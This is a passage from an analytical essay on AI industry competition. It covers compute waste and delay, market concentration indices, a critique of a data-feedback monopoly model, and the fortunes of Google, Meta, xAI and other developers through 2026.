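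If the large firm also takes four months longer than the rival to make decisions, its useful compute is always four months behind what it could have been. The frontier grows by a factor of 15^(1/3), or about 2.5, in that time, so the large firm's useful compute falls from 1.6 times the rival's to 0.65 times.

A company can make up for waste by buying more equipment, but the amount it needs to make up for delay grows exponentially with the length of the delay. To draw level, the large firm would need about 6.2 units instead of 4 if it were delayed by four months, and 37.5 if it were delayed by a year. Even if it wasted nothing, its 4 units would make up for a delay of only about six months.

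The result depends heavily on how fast the frontier moves:

| Yearly growth in useful compute | Lead from having 1.6 times as much | Factor lost in a four-month delay | Large firm after the delay (rival = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.1 months | 1.44 | 1.11 |
| 4.1-fold | 4.0 months | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| 10-fold | 2.4 months | 2.15 | 0.74 |
| 15-fold | 2.1 months | 2.47 | 0.65 |

Korinek and Vipra report that the computing power used in frontier models grew 4.1-fold a year over fifteen years, not counting better algorithms. At that rate, the two firms are level. In a November 2024 talk, summarised in Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure* (2025), Korinek estimated that effective computing power was growing tenfold a year. At that rate, the large firm loses its lead because of the delay. If growth slowed to threefold, the large firm would still be ahead despite its waste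 and four-month delay.

The type of delay matters too. If the company keeps building data centres during the delay and falls behind only in algorithms, it loses four months of threefold growth. That leaves it at 1.11, just ahead of its rival. The calculation at 15-fold growth applies to a company that delays both its research and its equipment purchases. A company that trains a model on time but releases it late, as Google did with its early chatbots, loses users and the lessons of real use, but its technical position may be much better than it looks from outside.

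A large firm may also find it easier to end a delay than to make up for it by spending more. In the example, the firm would return to 1.6 as soon as it caught up with its own schedule, without any new money. A rich company that has fallen behind may therefore recover suddenly, though real companies would take longer than the one in the example because people need time to learn what they missed.

However, a model trained with 1.6 times as much useful compute may be only slightly better, and customers may not notice the difference. Outsiders also can't observe how much computing power a company wastes, so nobody can calculate the real equivalents of 1.6 or 0.65 for Google and Anthropic. Still, the example shows that "ten times the resources" is a weak argument when the other side is a year ahead.

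### How concentrated each layer is

If size were decisive, a few companies should already dominate. Economists often measure this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares:

HHI = 10,000 × (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market with four equal firms scores 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal firms that would produce that score. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu applied the index to each layer of the AI industry, using data as of July 2026.

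| Layer | How the index measures shares | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Number of frontier models each organisation released in 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
| Model usage | Activity on OpenRouter, 20 July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | Revenue in 2025 | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | Supplier shares in 2025 | 4,174 | 2.4 |
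| Advanced chip packaging | Supplier shares in 2025 | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | One manufacturer, ASML | about 10,000 | 1 |

Akimitsu gives no index for AI accelerators, but the leading supplier's 86 per cent alone would contribute about 7,400.

The low figures for models are less reassuring than they look. A count of models gives a minor release the same weight as a model that hundreds of millions of people use. OpenRouter's data covers only requests made through its service, which passes them to many companies' models, so it leaves out people who open ChatGPT or Gemini directly. Chinese developers had about 66 per cent of OpenRouter's activity in July 2026, but they are unlikely to have that share of AI use as a whole. The cloud index uses revenue as a proxy for computing capacity. Akimitsu also leaves out the squares of the smallest firms' shares where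 a source reports only their total, so the true scores are somewhat higher.

The index also treats partners as competitors. At the end of 2023, ChatGPT had 39 per cent of spending, Microsoft 30 and Google 7, and these three shares alone contribute 2,470 to the index. Counting OpenAI and Microsoft as one, because both sold access to the same models, would raise that figure to 4,810. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic create the same problem to a lesser degree, since neither company controls Anthropic.

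Cen and colleagues also calculated an index, but from the number of reported relationships rather than from sales. Computing and hardware companies score 540 out of 10,000, and AI model companies score 360. These figures are not comparable with Akimitsu's, because a $10 million partnership counts as much as a $10 billion one. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising. Two of their measures support this, including the share of relationships that the top tenth of organisations hold. But the equivalent number of equal firms also trended upwards, which suggests that concentration is falling.

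The established firms are strongest in cloud computing, where the three largest providers hold 63 per cent of the market. Other companies hold near-monopolies further up the supply chain. TSMC does about 90 per cent of advanced packaging, and ASML alone makes the machines for the most advanced chips. A technology company that designs its own accelerators may avoid Nvidia's prices, but it still depends on these kinds of suppliers. Their power limits established firms as well as newer ones, although a large customer can probably get better terms.

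### Whether user data creates a natural monopoly

Even a modest lead could become permanent if it reinforced itself. A better model attracts more users, whose questions and corrections provide data that improves the next model. Zhang and Zhang (2026) built a mathematical model of this loop in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* and concluded that the market can tip into monopoly without predatory pricing or any barrier to entry.

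In their model, a company's stock of useful data *D* changes according to this equation:

d*D*/d*t* = η*Q* − μ*D*

Here *Q* is how much people use the company's AI, η is how much useful data each unit of use produces, and μ is the rate at which old data loses its value. The outcome depends on the ratio η/μ. In simulations with four companies, one started with 10 per cent more data than the rest. When the ratio was below about 1.5, that company's advantage faded and the four shared the market. Above that, its advantage grew until it had a monopoly.

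The paper does not measure this ratio for any real company. Its main scenario sets the ratio at 1.2, deliberately below the threshold, so its baseline is a stable market with several firms. The paper suggests that the industry moves past the threshold as developers rely more on user feedback and synthetic data, but it does not estimate when.

There is also a problem with the mathematics. The paper gives this condition for monopoly:

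(η*Q* / μ*D*) × θ(1 − 1/*N*) × γ(1 − α) > δ₂

The middle term is how strongly customers respond to a better model when there are *N* companies. The next is how much extra data improves a model, and δ₂ is the force that pulls the companies back together. When the data stock is steady, the first equation makes *D* equal to η*Q*/μ, so the first term is always exactly 1 and the ratio that is supposed to decide the outcome cancels out. With the paper's baseline values, the rest of the left side is 1.875 × 0.845, or about 1.58, while δ₂ is 0.6. The formula therefore predicts monopoly in the same scenario where the simulation finds a stable market. The two do not appear to agree closely, although Zhang and Zhang write that they do, and this makes the figure of 1.5 hard to trust.

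Several of the paper's assumptions also favour a self-reinforcing lead. It assumes that a company learns only from its own users and cannot buy data. The paper mentions that competitors can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, but the data equation omits this. The loop also rewards the company with the most AI users, which is not necessarily the largest company. OpenAI had the most AI users in 2023.

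The evidence so far is against a natural monopoly. OpenAI's position was a reasonable test, because at the end of 2023 its models accounted for 69 per cent of spending on generative AI, if Microsoft's products are included. A strong feedback loop should have carried it further ahead. Instead, many developers passed the original GPT-4 within a year, and Anthropic, then too small to have its own entry in the figures, became a trillion-dollar company by 2026. OpenAI did keep a large lead in users in late 2024, so the loop may have slowed its competitors without stopping them. A loop could also become stronger as AI systems carry out longer tasks and learn more from whether they succeed.

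Two other simulations in the paper bear more on resources than on data. In one, a single company permanently increases its investment by half while the other three don't change theirs, and it takes nearly the whole market within five years. In the other, a leading company stops investing, and its share falls from 25 per cent to almost nothing within three years. The second result doesn't match the 23 per cent annual decline the paper reports for it, which would leave the company with about 12 per cent. The first assumes that competitors never respond to their losses. Still, both results fit the waste-and-delay example. A company that can keep outspending its rivals has a real advantage, as long as it keeps investing.

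## Google's record in AI, 2017 to 2026

Google has all the advantages that might let a large company lead despite waste, including its own chips and products that people already use. Its employees have also complained for years about how it is run. If resources can outweigh a bad culture at any company, they should at Google.

Google's results have fluctuated so far. Its models led important benchmarks in November 2025, February 2026 and October 2026. Between February and October 2026, its next large model ran months late, and some of its best-known researchers left for competitors.

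### The transformer and the response to ChatGPT

In June 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. Earlier language models mostly read a text one word after another. A transformer processes a whole passage at once, which lets many chips share the work, and learns how much each word should affect the reading of every other word. The researchers tested it on translation, and their record-setting English-to-French system took three and a half days to train on eight graphics chips. The invention therefore needed little of Google's money, and anyone could use it once the paper was out.

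Google used the transformer mainly to improve its existing product, search. In 2019 it added BERT, a transformer that helps interpret queries, to its search engine. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer paper's eight authors, built a chatbot called Meena with his colleague Daniel De Freitas. Google described Meena in a paper in January 2020 but did not release it, and in 2021 the two men left to found Character.AI. By August 2023 all eight authors had left Google. Most of them started companies, and one joined OpenAI.

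The departures don't prove that Google drove its inventors out. "Attention Is All You Need" was so famous that its authors could raise money easily, and over six years some of them would probably have left any employer. Shazeer's case is better evidence, because Google declined to release the product he had built.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At a staff meeting the following month, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, said that a company of Google's size had to be more careful than a startup because it risked more damage to its reputation, according to CNBC. That may have been sound judgement or a bureaucratic excuse. The replacement effect would also make a company slow to release a product that might replace its very profitable search engine.

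Google's managers then hurried to announce a chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Its first advertisement contained a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Some employees had complained that Google was too cautious, and others now complained that the launch was rushed. Both complaints could be right, because a company that has rarely released this kind of product may do it badly whether or not it hurries.

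### The merger and the recovery

Until 2023 Google had two large AI laboratories. Google Brain was part of its research division in California, and DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, worked from London with a lot of independence. Both developed large language models, which split Google's researchers and computing power. In April 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged them into Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis.

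The merger was the closest parallel in AI to the arrival of new managers at Leibenstein's Egyptian refinery, but its results took much longer to appear. The merged laboratory made Gemini Ultra, its answer to GPT-4, available to the public in February 2024, almost eleven months after GPT-4's release. By the waste-and-delay calculation, a delay that long can cancel a very large advantage in equipment.

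Google had another failure the same month, when Gemini's image generator produced historically implausible scenes, such as Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms of the Second World War. Google stopped it from generating images of people and did not begin to restore the feature until August. The company said its engineers had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense, and that the model had also become more cautious than they intended. Pichai told employees that the results were unacceptable and promised a better launch process. Critics blamed the company's politics. On either account, the mistake came partly from the extra care people at Google had taken over how the images would look.

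In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in the licensing deal with Character.AI that brought Shazeer back. Google then made him one of the leaders of Gemini. In spring 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the top of the leaderboard based on users' votes. That April, Hassabis put Josh Woodward in charge of the Gemini app. Woodward had run the team behind NotebookLM, a successful research assistant.

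Gemini 3 followed on 18 November 2025. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3* that it beat OpenAI's best models on several major benchmarks. The Gemini app had 650 million monthly users by then, while ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. The comparison flatters Google, because a monthly count includes people who use an app less than once a week. Two weeks later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red", as Google's managers had done after ChatGPT's release.

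Koray Kavukcuoglu, then Google's chief AI architect, admitted that the company had fallen behind. "For a long time, this has been a chase," he said in an interview summarised in Wallstreetcn's *How can Gemini turn the tide* (2025). It attributes Gemini's turnaround to reorganised teams, an emphasis on usability and better use of Google's infrastructure. Kavukcuoglu also told Albergotti that new products were ready on the same day as the model because the research and product teams worked closely.

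These explanations deserve some suspicion, because the people who gave them had run the reorganisation and had just won. Nineteen months before Gemini 3, the merged laboratory still could not show images of people. If the merger caused the recovery, it took 31 months, and Google also bought far more computing power during that time. An outsider cannot tell how much each contributed. Still, the recovery falsified the LessWrong commenter's main example within a year of the exchange.

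### The slump of 2026

Google stayed ahead for a while. In February 2026 it released Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports topped the Intelligence Index, a single score that the testing company Artificial Analysis calculates from a set of benchmarks. Google then stopped releasing large models. It kept releasing Flash models, its smaller and cheaper line, but did not release Gemini 3.5 Pro.

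By July it was months late. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* drew on conversations with half a dozen current and former DeepMind employees, most of whom feared retaliation if they gave their names. "We're behind," one of them said. They gave several reasons:

- A DeepMind employee who had worked on training models said that Google had not made coding agents a priority because it was racing to defend search from ChatGPT. (A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software with little help.)
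- Some tied the low morale to an agreement with the Pentagon in April that let the military use Google's technology. Several employees had resigned over it publicly, and according to Axios' sources it often came up in exit interviews.
- Others put the burnout down to the feeling of always being one step behind competitors.
- Alex Turner, a research scientist who had resigned over the military contracts, said that Hassabis was less consistently present inside the company than Altman and Dario Amodei seemed to be in theirs.

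Shazeer had left again, this time for OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work at DeepMind, had gone to Anthropic. Google's $2.7 billion had bought less than two years of Shazeer's time and a licence to his startup's technology. Gemini 3 came out in that time, and Google may well think the price was worth it. L Rudolf L's claim that talent is hard to buy looks about half right here, since Google paid to bring Shazeer back and he still left.

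Google denied that poor morale was holding back its models or that employees were leaving in large numbers because of the Pentagon. It told Axios that a smaller share of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90 per cent of people offered AI jobs accepted.

The attrition figure is good evidence against the claim of a mass exodus, which half a dozen interviews could never have established, but it doesn't show whether Google was losing the people who mattered most. If a laboratory with a steady staff of 2,000 researchers loses 200 one year and 160 the next, its attrition rate falls from 10 to 8 per cent, even if the 160 include the leaders of its main project. The acceptance rate also leaves out anyone who lost interest in Google before it could make an offer. Employees who agreed to talk to a reporter are not a representative sample either,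 so both sides may have described the company accurately.

Google had far more money than its newer competitors, but its free cash flow (the money left after investment) had turned negative despite its search profits. It was on track to invest $190 billion in 2026. Cloud revenue had grown by 82 per cent, but search revenue was slightly below what Wall Street expected.

On 5 August Pichai changed the leadership. Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day and became its chair and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, while Kavukcuoglu took over Gemini. Dean left after 27 years to start a research organisation, with Google as a founding investor. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis presented Hassabis's move as his own choice, made to concentrate on the wider consequences of AGI. It may have been, but the LessWrong commenter could no longer easily cite Hassabis's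 job as a sign that Google tolerated losing.

According to the same announcement, the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users, 46 per cent more than in November 2025. The missing model evidently did not drive ordinary users away. But in July no Gemini model was among the ten most used on OpenRouter, where software developers can switch between models easily. Google's distribution seems to have protected it mainly where switching takes some effort.

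On 1 September, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared it with four other leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, but none from Google. By then, Google had shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro without releasing it.

### Gemini 4

Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced Google's next large model on 30 September and described it as a model for real-world coding, office work and cyber defence. It was the company's first model above the Flash class in over seven months. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave it 53 points on the firm's index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had led the index in February, now scored only 30 because Artificial Analysis had made the tests harder.

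Argon was weaker at office work than its overall score suggested. On a test of long professional assignments, it met 65 per cent of the items on the graders' checklists, the highest proportion Artificial Analysis had recorded. But it scored lower on the quality of its analysis and lower still on presentation.

Four weeks later Argon fell behind GPT-6 Astra, which it had tied, although neither model had changed. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests in its index, and 60 per cent of the index then relied on questions or answers that developers could not have seen. It also added a coding benchmark that tests whether the person in charge of a software project would accept the model's change. On the new version Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, GPT-6 Astra 57 and Argon 50, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places.

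That suggested Google had been good mainly at familiar tests. The next day, however, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked it first on the same new index, with a score of 59. It led on four of the nine tests, mostly in science, reasoning and factual knowledge, but not in coding or office work. On the office test it trailed models from xAI, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot.

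| Date in 2026 (new tests) | Google's best | OpenAI's best | Anthropic's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October | Argon, 50 | GPT-6 Astra, 57 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |
| 28 October | Carbon, 59 | GPT-6 Astra, 57 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |
| 18 November | Neon, 61 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 62 | Claude Fable 5.2, above 62 |

Google's own figures are more favourable. Google DeepMind's published table compares Carbon with three competing models on 17 benchmarks. Carbon beats all three on 14, ties with GPT-6 Astra on one, and loses on a coding test and a test of operating a computer. However, developers choose which benchmarks to publish, and some of the margins are tiny, such as 9.6 per cent against GPT-6 Astra's 9.5 on one coding test.

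Carbon's lead was also brief, lasting at most three weeks and probably twelve days, and most people could not use the model during that time. At first Google gave it only to selected cybersecurity specialists. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates its general release to 10 November, one day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that by 17 November Fable 5.2 was first and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

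Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked it third, with a score of 61. The two weak areas had improved. Neon had the best presentation score of any model on the office test, where Argon had done badly seven weeks earlier. On coding agents, it matched Anthropic's best, at less than half the cost per task of Fable 5.2.

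The gap between the top models was small going into December. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 led the index only at its most expensive setting, and that one setting lower the leading models tied at 62. Neon scored 61.

Users who voted without knowing which model they were judging ranked Google higher. In the last full week of November, Carbon, Argon and Neon took the top three places on the Arena leaderboard, as IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported, although a Meta model tied with Neon. No OpenAI model was in the top ten. Carbon had 1,527 points and Fable 5.2 had 1,502. On the usual formula for such ratings, the chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model is:

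1 / (1 + 10^(−25/400)) ≈ 0.54

So voters would choose Carbon over Fable 5.2 about 54 times in 100. But for building web pages, Fable 5.2 led with 1,822 points to Carbon's 1,769, which means voters would choose Fable 5.2 about 58 times in 100.

At the start of December 2026, Google ranked third on the main composite of tests, first with ordinary users, and behind Anthropic in the kind of programming that users can see. It was one of three companies at the frontier and did not dominate the other two.

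### Why Gemini 3.5 Pro was late

The LessWrong commenter would expect bureaucracy to be the explanation, but there is little direct evidence for it in 2026. None of the complaints that Axios reported was about committees or layers of approval. Google also released Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash while the larger model was missing, which suggests that its approval process wasn't blocking every release, although a small model may need fewer approvals than a flagship. After Google announced the Gemini 4 models, the public waited only about two weeks for Argon and 13 days for Carbon. Nobody outside Google knows how long the reviews before the announcements took.

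The new management deserves little credit for the recovery either. Kavukcuoglu took over only eight weeks before Argon, and Hassabis's message to staff that day already mentioned progress on Gemini 4. The work had begun under the old structure, while employees were describing low morale to reporters. At most, the change of leadership helped Google finish and release that work.

The explanation that Google chose to defend search first has better support, even though Axios had it from only one employee. If it is right, Google should have been weak at coding agents in particular, and it was. On a test of work in a programmer's command line, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored about 4 per cent, while Argon scored 57 per cent and Carbon 64 per cent. Artificial Analysis noted that Google had historically underperformed in this area. A jump of that size within eight months suggests that Google had been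 able to build coding agents all along and had put its effort elsewhere, since an organisation incapable of the work would probably have taken longer to catch up.

The choice may not have been a mistake. Search pays for much of Google's AI, and investors watch it closely. Google announced Carbon on the same day as its third-quarter results, which showed strong growth in cloud computing but weak growth in search advertising. Its shares fell by nearly 10 per cent after hours, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google’s new AI model*. Google had just taken first place in AI, but investors apparently cared more about search advertising. Managers who answer to those investors would have good reason to protect search even in an efficient company.

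But this is a better explanation for Google's models being bad at coding than for Gemini 3.5 Pro being late. It is plausible that Google held the model back because it compared badly with competitors' coding agents, which would connect the two problems, but Google has not said so.

The timing makes it less likely that anger over the Pentagon contract delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google signed the agreement in April, when the model should already have been well advanced if it was months late by July. Some employees, including Turner, clearly left because of the contract, and resignations could have slowed the last stages of development. Axios did not report that Shazeer or Jumper left for that reason. If the anger had seriously damaged the laboratory's work, its output would probably have suffered in the autumn too, but Google released four models in seven weeks.

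Chance deserves more weight than it usually gets in explaining why a company falls behind. Axios itself added that developers overtake one another all the time and that leads tend to be short. If four equally good developers compete, and each is equally likely to be the next leader whenever the lead changes hands, the chance that a particular developer fails to take the lead five times in a row is (3/4)⁵, or about 24 per cent. A long period out of first place would therefore not be unusual, even for a company with nothing wrong with it. The example is too simple, because real leads also depend on money and skill, but observers who look for a cultural cause each time a company falls behind will find one even when there is none.

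Luck also plays a part in large training runs, because it is difficult to predict what a new one will produce, as Albergotti noted about Gemini 3. If Gemini 3.5 Pro turned out disappointing while Gemini 4 looked promising, then dropping the weaker model was sensible, and the "delay" was partly a decision to skip a generation. However, luck cannot easily explain the specific weakness in coding.

Of the four explanations, I expect a well-informed outsider would give the most weight to the priority Google gave to search, and the next most to ordinary variation. Google put search first because it had an old business to protect, which is a problem of incumbency rather than waste.

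### What Google's case says about culture

Google's record refutes the claim that a company with its problems can never lead. It led in November 2025, after three years of complaints about how it worked, and again in October 2026, three months after employees told reporters that it was behind. But one example isn't enough to judge whether such companies usually fail to lead.

Culture is also a poor explanation for changes this fast. Habits and incentives in a company of Google's size take years to change, while its position changed four times in the twelve months after Gemini 3. Culture could still lower Google's average position, so that a better-run Google would have led for ten months of the year instead of two or three.

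It is hard to tell whether Google wastes its resources. It spends $190 billion a year and is only about level with Anthropic and OpenAI, which may be a sign of waste. But much of that money builds data centres for cloud customers, including Anthropic, and some of it serves search and YouTube. Estimating the waste would require knowing how much computing power the Gemini researchers received, which Google does not publish.

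Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* quotes Kavukcuoglu as saying that releases are faster because Google's researchers and its models now work "hand in hand". If he is right, AI tools as well as people contributed to the autumn recovery, which makes it even harder to judge the company's culture from its results.

Google has great wealth, a search engine to protect, a divided research history and a public reputation for caution, so studying Google alone cannot separate the effects of these factors. Companies that combine these factors differently are more useful for that. Meta, for example, has comparable wealth but no search engine to defend.

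## How well resources predict results at other AI developers

A developer's wealth poorly predicts the quality of its models. The table ranks ten developers by their best score on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis introduced in October 2026. Most scores come from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* at the end of that month. The top three developers released newer models in November, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives the leader's score.

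| Developer | Founded | Money behind its AI | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Largest share offering ever, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| OpenAI | 2015 | $11 billion or $15 billion raised in November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
| Google | 1998 | On track to invest $190 billion in 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 |
| Meta | 2004 | Advertising profits; $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale AI | Muse Wonder Full | 50 |
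| xAI | 2023 | Part of SpaceX, which agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion | Grok 4.7 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Began inside a Chinese hedge fund | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 |
| Mistral | 2023 | Venture capital | Mistral Large 4 | 26 |
| Amazon | 1994 | Retail and cloud profits | Nova models | no score |
| Microsoft | 1975 | Software and cloud profits | Phi models | no score |
| Apple | 1976 | Profits from devices | none listed | no score |

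The figures in the money column can't be used to rank developers, because they mix a year's investment with funding rounds and takeovers. A one-point gap between models also means little, because the scores of several older models rose by a point in November even though the models hadn't changed.

A developer's age and size predict almost nothing about its results here. The top four includes two of the five established firms and two of the five younger companies. The other three established firms have no scored model, but Microsoft and Amazon each own part of a leading developer and may have decided that was enough.

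Among the younger companies, the richer ones have better models, but success also brings in money. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes a loop at OpenAI and Anthropic in which early success attracted investment, customers and talented staff, which led to more success. The essayist Gwern recalls in *Is OpenAI OK?* that in 2020 OpenAI had far fewer resources than DeepMind, Google Brain or Meta's AI laboratory, so a ranking by budget would have put it below all three. Budget predicts results better in 2026, partly because investors have since funded the companies that succeeded.

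A company seems to need a very large budget to reach the top in AI, but having one doesn't guarantee even a respectable place. In spring 2026, Second Thoughts counted only five companies that had been able to spend the billions of dollars a leading model costs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. On the October leaderboard, the best model from any other company was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese startup Moonshot, with 46 points. That was 13 points behind first place but 11 ahead of xAI.

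The table cannot isolate the effect of culture, because the company that pays for a machine is often not the one that uses it. Suppose Amazon owns 100 units of computing power and rents 60 of them to Anthropic, and that Amazon's own models are worth 20 and Anthropic's 50. Dividing by the computing power each company owns gives Amazon an efficiency of 0.2 and gives no meaningful figure for Anthropic, which owns none. Dividing by the computing power each company uses gives Amazon 20/40, or 0.5, and Anthropic 50/60, or about 0.83. Amazon looks more than twice as efficient in the second calculation, although its culture is the same. AI spending can also have benefits that no model index would measure, such as the apparent improvement in Meta's advertising.

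### Meta after Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, which disappointed many developers who tried it. Meta had entered a specially tuned version in a leaderboard ranked by users' votes, instead of the version people could download. Meta was one of the world's richest companies while it developed the model, so lack of money does not explain the model's poor reception.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then rebuilt the AI organisation. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the effort. It also made job offers, some reportedly worth more than $100 million, to researchers at OpenAI and other competitors. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left to found a startup after clashing with Meta's leaders over the direction of research.

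The new team released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, a year after Llama 4. That spring, Second Thoughts wrote that Meta's AI work suffered from dysfunction and leadership changes, and saw no obvious reason to expect it ever to produce a leading general model. By 2 September, Meta had released its fourth Muse Spark model in five months. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) reports that only two models, both Claude, ranked above it, although only Meta's partners could then use the version tested.

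Meta's next model, Muse Wonder Full, did even better at first. It came second on the index in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models*. But on version 5 of the index, Meta's models fell further than their main competitors did.

| Model | Score on the previous version | Score on version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 50 |
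| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 |
| Muse Wonder | 52 | 43 |

Muse Wonder Full went from 3 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the older tests to 7 behind on the new ones. Meta may have prepared its models for the older tests, or the new ones may happen to cover its weak areas. Meta's standing also depends on who is judging, because Muse Wonder tied with Google's Neon in the users' vote. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reports that a Meta employee told Axios in August that the company still felt behind the leading laboratories, which gives some support to the less flattering result.

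Meta's recovery partly supports the LessWrong commenter, since the company had plenty of money before the reorganisation and still did badly. But it also counts against the commenter, because Meta could afford to replace the people in charge and went from Llama 4 to third place in only about 17 months. L Rudolf L argued that money is a poor way to get talent. Meta's experience suggests that a company can buy talent at an extraordinary price, at least when the talented people have already proved themselves elsewhere.

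This still doesn't isolate the effect of management, because Meta's equipment improved along with its leadership. Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power. Meta was also 15 points behind Anthropic by the end of November.

### xAI's rapid entry

An established firm's head start in data centres is less of a barrier than it seems if a newcomer is willing to pay for speed. Elon Musk's xAI had no existing AI laboratory to build on, but in 2024 it assembled 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis. It ran gas turbines at the site while it waited for enough power from the grid. In July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 briefly had the highest score on the Intelligence Index.

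xAI could not keep up that pace. By spring 2026 important employees were leaving, and the company had so little use for Colossus 1 that it was handing the data centre to Anthropic, according to Second Thoughts. Musk merged xAI into SpaceX, his rocket company, and agreed to buy Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool. In August Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's best model at the time. Musk predicted that the next version would "exceed all current models".

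Grok 4.7 scored 35 on version 5 of the index, 22 points behind GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol also scored 35 at its lowest setting, and cost $0.16 per task compared with $6.18 for Grok 4.7.

xAI was very unlike an old bureaucracy. It was three years old, its founder controlled it, and it had spare computing power, yet it fell behind. So when an established firm gets poor results from a huge budget, layers of approval are only one possible explanation.

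### How long leads last

No developer has recently held first place for long. Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI studied the organisation's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. After GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for just over three months.

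Lee counted changes in the leading model, so a company that replaced its own leading model added one to the total. Between the start of September and the end of November 2026, the leaders of the Intelligence Index were, in order, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2. The leading model changed three times, but the leading company changed only twice, from Anthropic to Google and back. If two-thirds of Lee's 17 changes were also between companies, that would be about 11. Three changes are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the true number of changes between companies is probably well below 17.

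The lead can also change hands often within a closed group. Three companies could take turns leading every few months without any of them falling out of the top three. Customers would still benefit because the companies compete on price and quality, but an outsider would have no better chance of joining them. For social calcification, that chance matters more than the order within the group.

The evidence suggests that a small group of developers leads, and that the positions just below them change much more. Epoch AI found that American developers had made every model at the frontier since 2023. The top three companies in December 2026 all existed before ChatGPT, and the youngest, Anthropic, was founded in 2021. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that four other developers, xAI, Moonshot, Meta and the Chinese company Z AI, had all come within single digits of first place since early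 June.

### Open-weight models

The group would matter less if anyone could soon get an equally good model for free. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the file of numbers that makes up the model, so others can run and modify it without paying for its training. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The gap was three months in an October 2025 analysis. As in the earlier example, a four-month lag can be equivalent to having about 40 per cent as much useful computing power.

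The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader looked much larger on version 5 of the Intelligence Index. On the previous version, it was 3 points. On version 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader, but Moonshot had not yet published its weights. The best models that people could download were 26 points behind.

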